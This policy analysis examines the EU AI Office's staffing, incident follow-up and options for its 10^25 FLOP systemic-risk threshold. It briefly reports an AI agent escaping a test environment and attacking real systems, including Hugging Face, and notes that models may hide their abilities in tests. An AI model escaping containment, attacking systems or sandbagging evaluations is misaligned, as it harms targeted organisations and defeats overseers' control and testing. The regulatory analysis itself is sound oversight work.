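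A few days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Her remark about the press doesn't contradict what the officials said in July. They were talking about the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed, and she may have meant later incidents or those at other companies.

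Her remark is better evidence of poor monitoring by the companies than of an overstretched office. Providers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, however many staff the office has. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but almost everything the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI. More staff could help the office compare press reports with providers' reports sooner and ask about any incident the providers hadn't reported.

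The follow-up to the August requests is harder to judge. About 11 weeks after the office sent them, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the office was analysing their answers. The analysis was slow if the replies came in September, but not if they came in late October. The Commission hasn't published the deadlines it set.

Outsiders know even less about independent testing. In its August requests, the office asked companies how they use external evaluators, but their answers are confidential. The office's own tests could hardly have produced a result yet, because the detailed rules have applied only since 10 August. An evaluation that began that day and took 15 weeks would have ended on 23 November.

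How frontier models are tested before release is the sign most worth watching next. In her October interview, Virkkunen saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough. Outsiders can start a count from the reports developers publish with their models, noting who tested each frontier model, for which risks, and whether the results came before release.

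### Other reasons for slow action

Action might be slow because the law doesn't clearly cover what happened, rather than because of a staff shortage. The AI Act exempts the "research, testing and development" of models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, but it's unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test environment and attacks real systems, as MLex (2026) reports. In September, lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the Act needs an update.

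Lawyers at the Commission may well have spent time on this question, but it's unlikely to explain the whole delay. MLex describes the OpenAI models involved as unreleased, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available in Europe. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The office eventually sent its questions, so it must have decided it had a legal basis for them.

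Political pressure from Washington is another possible cause. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU wants a global AI pact but has so far failed to persuade President Trump. The Commission therefore has a reason to avoid a dispute over American companies, but that doesn't show it held back. The office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, before the US midterm elections of 3 November.

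The office sent its incident questions three days after those elections, in which Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. That date could suggest political caution, but it also fits the timing of the final incident reports. If fear of Washington had been decisive, the office would more likely have questioned only the Chinese companies. Virkkunen also noted in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating, which makes the EU's questions look less like an attack on American business.

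The office's pace may also be normal for a new EU law. The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and in the first year the Commission opened formal cases but imposed no fines. By that standard, it isn't surprising that the AI Office had only sent questions by November 2026. Christoph argues that the early cases made platforms take the law more seriously even without fines, because the platforms saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings.

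The AI Office has fewer staff than the platform team, so matching that team's pace would be a good result. Even that pace might be too slow, because frontier models change faster than platforms, and several generations of models could come out during a case that takes a year.

The Commission can move faster when it knows what to ask and when. On 2 December 2026, the day an AI Act ban on apps that create fake nude images of people took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission had opened a formal investigation of X after sexually explicit images made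 with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. In both cases, anyone could see the apps or images, whereas evidence about an escaped agent is mostly in its developer's logs.

The AI Office also helps enforce the new ban and has a complaint tool for AI systems within its remit. Complaints about fake nudes deserve a quick answer, but they may go to the same small office that has to follow up on the agent incidents.

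Finally, the office may have chosen to take few formal steps, since it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission, this preference did not change in August. Outsiders can't see these dialogues, so they can't tell a busy informal process from inactivity. A staff shortage might also make this lighter option more attractive.

These explanations predict different patterns over the next year:

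| Main cause of delay | What an outsider would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | Slower follow-up with all providers, especially after the older models join the caseload in August 2027 |
| Limits of the law | Delays mainly for incidents during testing before release |
| Pressure from Washington | Slower action against US companies than against others in similar cases |
| Normal early pace | A first evaluation or formal case by August 2027, then faster follow-up |
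| Preference for dialogue | Few formal steps, but binding commitments or visible changes in providers' practices |

So far, the evidence fits all five about equally well. There has been one round of general requests and one round of questions about incidents. These two rounds are too little to show whether delays are growing, and they can't show whether the questions made any model safer.

The office's work would be much easier to judge if it published a few figures every six months: how many incident reports it received, the median number of days it took to respond, how many frontier models it or an external evaluator had tested, and how many replies were still waiting for a decision. None of these figures would reveal a company's secrets. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, would be a good place to ask for them. The office briefed the forum on enforcement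 on 16 November. One of the forum's two elected co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, has publicly questioned the office's priorities.

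## Changing the threshold or the resources behind it

If nothing changes, reviews of frontier models will be delayed longer each year, because the AI Office's paperwork is growing much faster than its staff. The EU could take some models off the office's list, ask less of their providers, or pay for more staff. The best choice depends on how much technical staff time each option would make available for frontier models and which risks it would allow the office to miss.

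The baseline is the earlier estimate for the end of 2028, assuming today's staff levels: 130 models, 650 days of paperwork, nine close reviews of 220 days each, and an average wait of 11.5 months for a frontier review.

### The power to move the line

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission writes delegated acts itself, under a power in an existing law. Parliament and the member states can block them but can't rewrite them.

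Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and it normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. After adopting the act, it sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can object within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. A change would therefore take roughly five to eight months from published draft to legal effect.

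The wording of Article 51(3) also limits the reasons the Commission can give for changing the threshold. It mentions technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but not a shortage of staff. To raise the threshold, the Commission would have to argue that 10^25 FLOP no longer picks out the most advanced models. The largest known training run, Grok 4, seems to support that argument, since it used about 50 times as much compute. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

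### What the Commission has done with this power

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

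That October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Outside experts wrote the study, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position, although the JRC managed the project in close collaboration with the AI Office.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but left the criteria for systemic risk for later. The top priority was the procedural rules for enforcement, which the Commission adopted that summer. Work on the threshold has been slower. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that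 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

The Commission did not appear to have published a draft delegated act by late November 2026. The AI Board discussed recent technological developments on 18 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission may be preparing a change it hasn't announced.

### A higher fixed line

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148. That is about half their median of 165 for 10^25 FLOP. They also forecast how many new models each year will use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The figures in the table's other columns are the differences between their cumulative medians from one year to the next, so all four columns show new models per year.

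| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 17 | 15 |

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The median estimates of the cumulative number of models above 10^26 FLOP are 24, 47 and 81 for the ends of 2026, 2027 and 2028. For 10^25 FLOP, they are 23, 45 and 77 for the ends of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would do that for the new models of 2026, but not for those of 2027.

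With 81 of these models worldwide, the AI Office would have about 64 on its list instead of 130, if the EU counts the same share as before. Removing the other 66 would save 330 days of paperwork a year, enough time for one and a half close reviews. The average wait for a frontier review would fall from 11.5 months to 4.7. The drop is this large only because the unit's workload was so close to its capacity. Four or five extra staff would provide the same 330 days at the unit's present rate of 73 technical days per person.

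The saving would be larger if the office had planned to give all 66 models a light check. At 15 days each, those checks would take 990 days. But with today's staff, most trailing models wouldn't get one, so the lower figure is more realistic.

Raising the threshold would be most useful before 2 August 2027, when the transition period for older models ends. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and only two above 10^26. Raising the threshold in time would therefore keep most of the older models off the list. If the office avoided 20 document checks at 15 days each, it would save 300 days just before the first high-risk duties begin. To be sure of meeting the 2 August deadline, the Commission would have to send the delegated act to Parliament and the Council by 2 February 2027, or by 2 May if neither asked for an extension.

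Providers of models between the two thresholds would no longer have to evaluate them for systemic risk, report serious incidents or protect the weights. The office would lose their notifications and Model Reports. Open-source models in this range, such as Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would regain their exemption from most of the ordinary documentation duties. A provider can't recall an open-source model after release, so losing early notice of one matters more than losing early notice of a closed one.

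#### Better algorithms and weaker links to compute

Over time, dangerous capabilities will appear in models below any fixed threshold. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. A capability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^26 after about 19 months, and less than 10^25 after just under four years. A higher threshold would therefore exempt developers of models with that capability from Article 55 much sooner after it first appears.

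Erben and colleagues reply that lowering the threshold to follow these capabilities would bring in many old models. They would use other tools for capabilities that have spread, and keep the threshold for new ones. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to give early warning of what the best models can do, but less sense if the EU wants the same duties for every model above a certain level of danger. They also raise the question of what the threshold is for, and much of the argument about the right number depends on the answer.

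They also point out that measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scales would be expensive, because it would take experiments with very large training runs. Such projections are also too uncertain to be much help. In their own forecast, the intervals for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP run from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026.

Compute is also only a rough guide to capability at any given time. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Developers can further weaken the link between compute and capability by improving an existing model with reinforcement learning and other later training. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if such training became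 the main source of progress and needed little extra compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although DeepSeek had used about a fifth of its compute for R1 on later training.

#### Designating models one at a time

A threshold doesn't have to cover every model with systemic risk, because the Commission can still designate models below it. But designation takes staff time, because someone has to notice the model, gather evidence without the documents that the provider of a systemic-risk model would have sent, write a decision that can withstand a court challenge, and perhaps deal with a request for reassessment later.

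Assuming each designation takes 60 technical days, five or six a year would use up the 330 days saved by raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The office would have time to designate two or three important open or unusually efficient models a year, but not to put back all the models that the higher threshold removed from its list.

### A line that moves with the largest training run

Setting the threshold relative to the largest model would avoid the need to raise it tenfold every two years. In Kumar and Manning's version, a model trained during a three-month period would face extra duties if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the start of that period. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

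The median forecast stays flat at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90 percent ranges running from 6 to 35. The true number could well be in the upper half of that range, because the method gave low estimates when tested on past years. Its median was nine for both 2021 and 2022, but the actual counts were 19 and 16.

The size of the office's list would depend on whether models can leave it. The medians for 2025 to 2028 add up to 60 models, or about 47 as the EU counts them. If a model left the list once the largest model used more than ten times its training compute, the list would hold at most about 18. With the largest models' compute growing 4.5-fold a year, even a model that was the largest at release would leave after 18 months. Under this rule, the office could do 10.9 to 11.6 close reviews a year, compared with nine under the current threshold.

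If the threshold depends on the largest training run so far, it can only rise, and a model that starts below it will stay below it unless the provider adds compute. Providers object that they can't plan for a changing threshold, because they commit to hardware up to a year before a training run and the run usually takes two to six months. But a threshold that only rises can remove a model's duties and can't add new ones, so providers would be uncertain about whether those duties will end. The Commission could remove most of that uncertainty by fixing a model's status when its main training run starts.

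If one developer finished a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold, and almost every other known model would immediately fall below it. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might also time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of a rival's largest run if that figure came from a confidential notification. The Commission could avoid much of this by basing the threshold on the fifth-largest run and rounding the result.

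Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall growth trend instead, which they estimate at four- to fivefold a year. This carries the opposite risk, that the threshold rises too quickly. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and rose 4.5-fold a year would exceed Grok 4's training compute in about 13 months. If no developer had trained a larger model by then, the presumption would cover no known models.

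It's also unclear whether a delegated act may replace a number with a formula. Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" the thresholds, and no court has ruled on how far that power extends. Setting a new number in each delegated act would be legally safer, but the procedure takes five to eight months, so with twice-yearly updates the Commission would be drafting the next figure before the last one had taken effect. An annual update that allows for the next year's growth looks more workable.

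### Adding capability or reach

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities, and Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria for designation in Annex XIII. The Commission could use capability tests to cover strong models below the compute threshold or exempt weak ones above it.

Only the second use saves time, and it doesn't save much. Suppose the 66 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP all qualified to leave. Checking each claim with an automated set of tests would take about three days, or 198 days in total, which is 60 percent of the time saved on paperwork. The office couldn't simply accept providers' own results, because providers would have a reason to want low scores. Most trailing models also fall behind only after release, when the Act offers no clear way to leave.

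Compute has a practical advantage over tests because a provider can estimate it before training, whereas benchmark scores come afterwards. A good arrangement might use compute to decide which providers must notify and capability to decide how long the full duties last, but using capability this way would require a change in the law.

A different kind of harm depends on a model's reach, meaning how many people and businesses use it. For example, a bias may do little damage in a small product but a lot in one that millions of people use. Another JRC study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure reach. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study treats the number of users as a possible key indicator. Annex XIII already presumes a high impact on the internal market when a model is available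 to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A reach criterion would lengthen the office's list, and other officials already cover part of the problem. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface. She sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights from ChatGPT's design and use. That law doesn't regulate how developers train models, so she wants the teams enforcing it and the AI Act to connect their risk assessments. Connecting them would help with popular chatbots sooner than a new criterion would, without adding models to the AI Safety unit's list.

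### Two tiers of duties above 10^25 FLOP

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could lighten the duties for less risky models while increasing their own capacity. In the EU, this could mean a lower tier from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and an upper tier above that. Lower-tier providers would still notify their models, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Only upper-tier providers would have to do full risk assessments and arrange external tests.

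If each lower-tier model took one day of paperwork instead of five, the office would save 264 days, four-fifths of what raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would save. The office would still know which models existed and hear about serious incidents. It would also already have a file on any model it needed to designate for the upper tier.

The drawback is that nobody would have to test lower-tier models for dangerous capabilities. A provider can't report a risk it hasn't looked for, and an incident report comes too late for an open-weight model. A short set of automated tests before release, at least for open models, would fill some of that gap. Testing the 66 models would take 198 days, so the office would have to give up most of the time saved to get better coverage.

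Article 55 places the same duties on providers of all systemic-risk models, so creating formal tiers would require amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, and legislators were working against deadlines. A revised Code of Practice could introduce some differences in treatment sooner, as the current Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule already does for certain models. However, the revised Code would help only with signatories and couldn't remove a legal duty.

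### Duties for developers instead of models

The EU could also attach the main duties to companies. Each large developer would maintain one safety programme for all its models, including those it only uses internally, and the office would review that programme. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

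Epoch AI's list has 12 developers. If the paperwork for each developer took 20 days a year, the total would be 240 days, and it wouldn't grow when OpenAI released another model. That would free 410 days compared with the baseline, slightly more than a higher fixed threshold would. The office would also learn more about security, internal monitoring and pressure on safety staff, which depend mostly on the company rather than the model.

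But a test based on revenue or hardware could miss a small company with a very capable model. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1-405B. The test might miss the next company like DeepSeek in its first year, when officials know least about it. Large developers could also move risky projects into subsidiaries, unless the law counted the whole group. A company-level review would still have to test individual models, because a well-run company can produce a dangerous model.

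For signatories, the Code's safety framework already covers part of this. Making companies the main subject of the duties would require rewriting more of Chapter V than adding tiers would. The political prospects are uncertain. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided in September 2026 whether to increase AI regulation, because of the possible costs if other countries didn't follow.

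### More staff, from the budget or from fees

Hiring more staff would improve the supervision of frontier models the most. If 20 of the roughly 40 recruits due in 2027 joined the AI Safety unit and worked on models, the unit's technical time would rise from 2,640 days to about 4,100. After handling the paperwork for all 130 models, the unit could do 15.7 close reviews a year, and the average wait would fall to 1.6 months. The 20 recruits would cost about €2 million a year, at €101,000 each.

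This estimate assumes that recruits need no training and divide their time as current staff do. Both assumptions are optimistic, especially for the first year. Most of the benefit would remain if only half of the recruits, ten people, joined. They would allow 12.4 reviews and cut the wait to 2.7 months, which is shorter than raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would achieve, and no model would be exempted from the current rules.

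The Commission can pay them from the EU budget without a change to the AI Act, but the annual budget may not grow with the caseload.

A fee on providers would be more dependable. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission's supervision costs, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income. That cap would work poorly for AI developers, because a company that spent everything it earned on chips would have no net income and pay nothing. A fee based on turnover or the number of new models would avoid this problem.

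Such a fee would not be a heavy burden even if the office had the proposed 160 staff. The higher of the earlier cost estimates, €12.5 million a year, is just over €1 million for each of 12 developers, or about €330,000 for each of the roughly 38 new models the EU might count in 2028. The per-model fee would be around 1 percent of the cost of a €30 million training run. It would also raise more money as the office's work grew, although it would be a bigger burden for a smaller company than for Google.

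The AI Act contains no supervisory fee, so Parliament and the Council would have to add one. Companies could then challenge it in court. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. A fee also wouldn't make qualified people apply, so faster hiring and better contracts may help more than extra money in the short term.

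### Comparing the remedies

Assigning at least ten of the 2027 recruits to frontier models looks like the best first step, because it doesn't reduce coverage or have to wait for a new law. If recruitment fails again, a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable fallback, particularly if the act takes effect before August 2027. In the long run, two tiers would be better than a higher threshold, because the office would still get notifications and incident reports from the lower tier.

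The estimates are for the end of 2028, when the AI Office could do nine close reviews a year without any change. They assume 36 staff, except in the row for recruits. "New law" means an amendment that Parliament and the Council adopt.

| Remedy | Caseload | Close reviews possible a year | Risk it may miss | Legal route | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 10^26 FLOP | 64 models | 10.5 | Efficient or open models just below the line | Delegated act | 5–8 months |
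| Line at a tenth of the largest run | 18–47 models | 10.9–11.6 | The same, and many models at once after one huge run | Delegated act for each new number; perhaps a new law for a formula | 5–8 months per change |
| Capability tests that release trailing models | 64 models at best | 9.6 | Models that hide their abilities in tests | Delegated act for the tests; new law for later release | A year or more |
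| Reach criterion | More than 130 models | Fewer than 9 | Little, but it diverts time from frontier models | Delegated act | 5–8 months |
| Two tiers, split at 10^26 FLOP | 130 models, 64 with full duties | 10.2 | Dangerous abilities nobody tested for in the lower tier | New law; partly the Code | A year or more |
| Duties for large developers | About 12 companies | 10.9 | Capable models from small companies | New law | Probably two years or more |
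| 20 more people, paid from the budget | 130 models | 15.7 | None by design, but recruitment may fail | Annual budget | During 2027, if hiring succeeds |
| 20 more people, paid by a fee | 130 models | 15.7 | The same | New law | A year or more, plus hiring |
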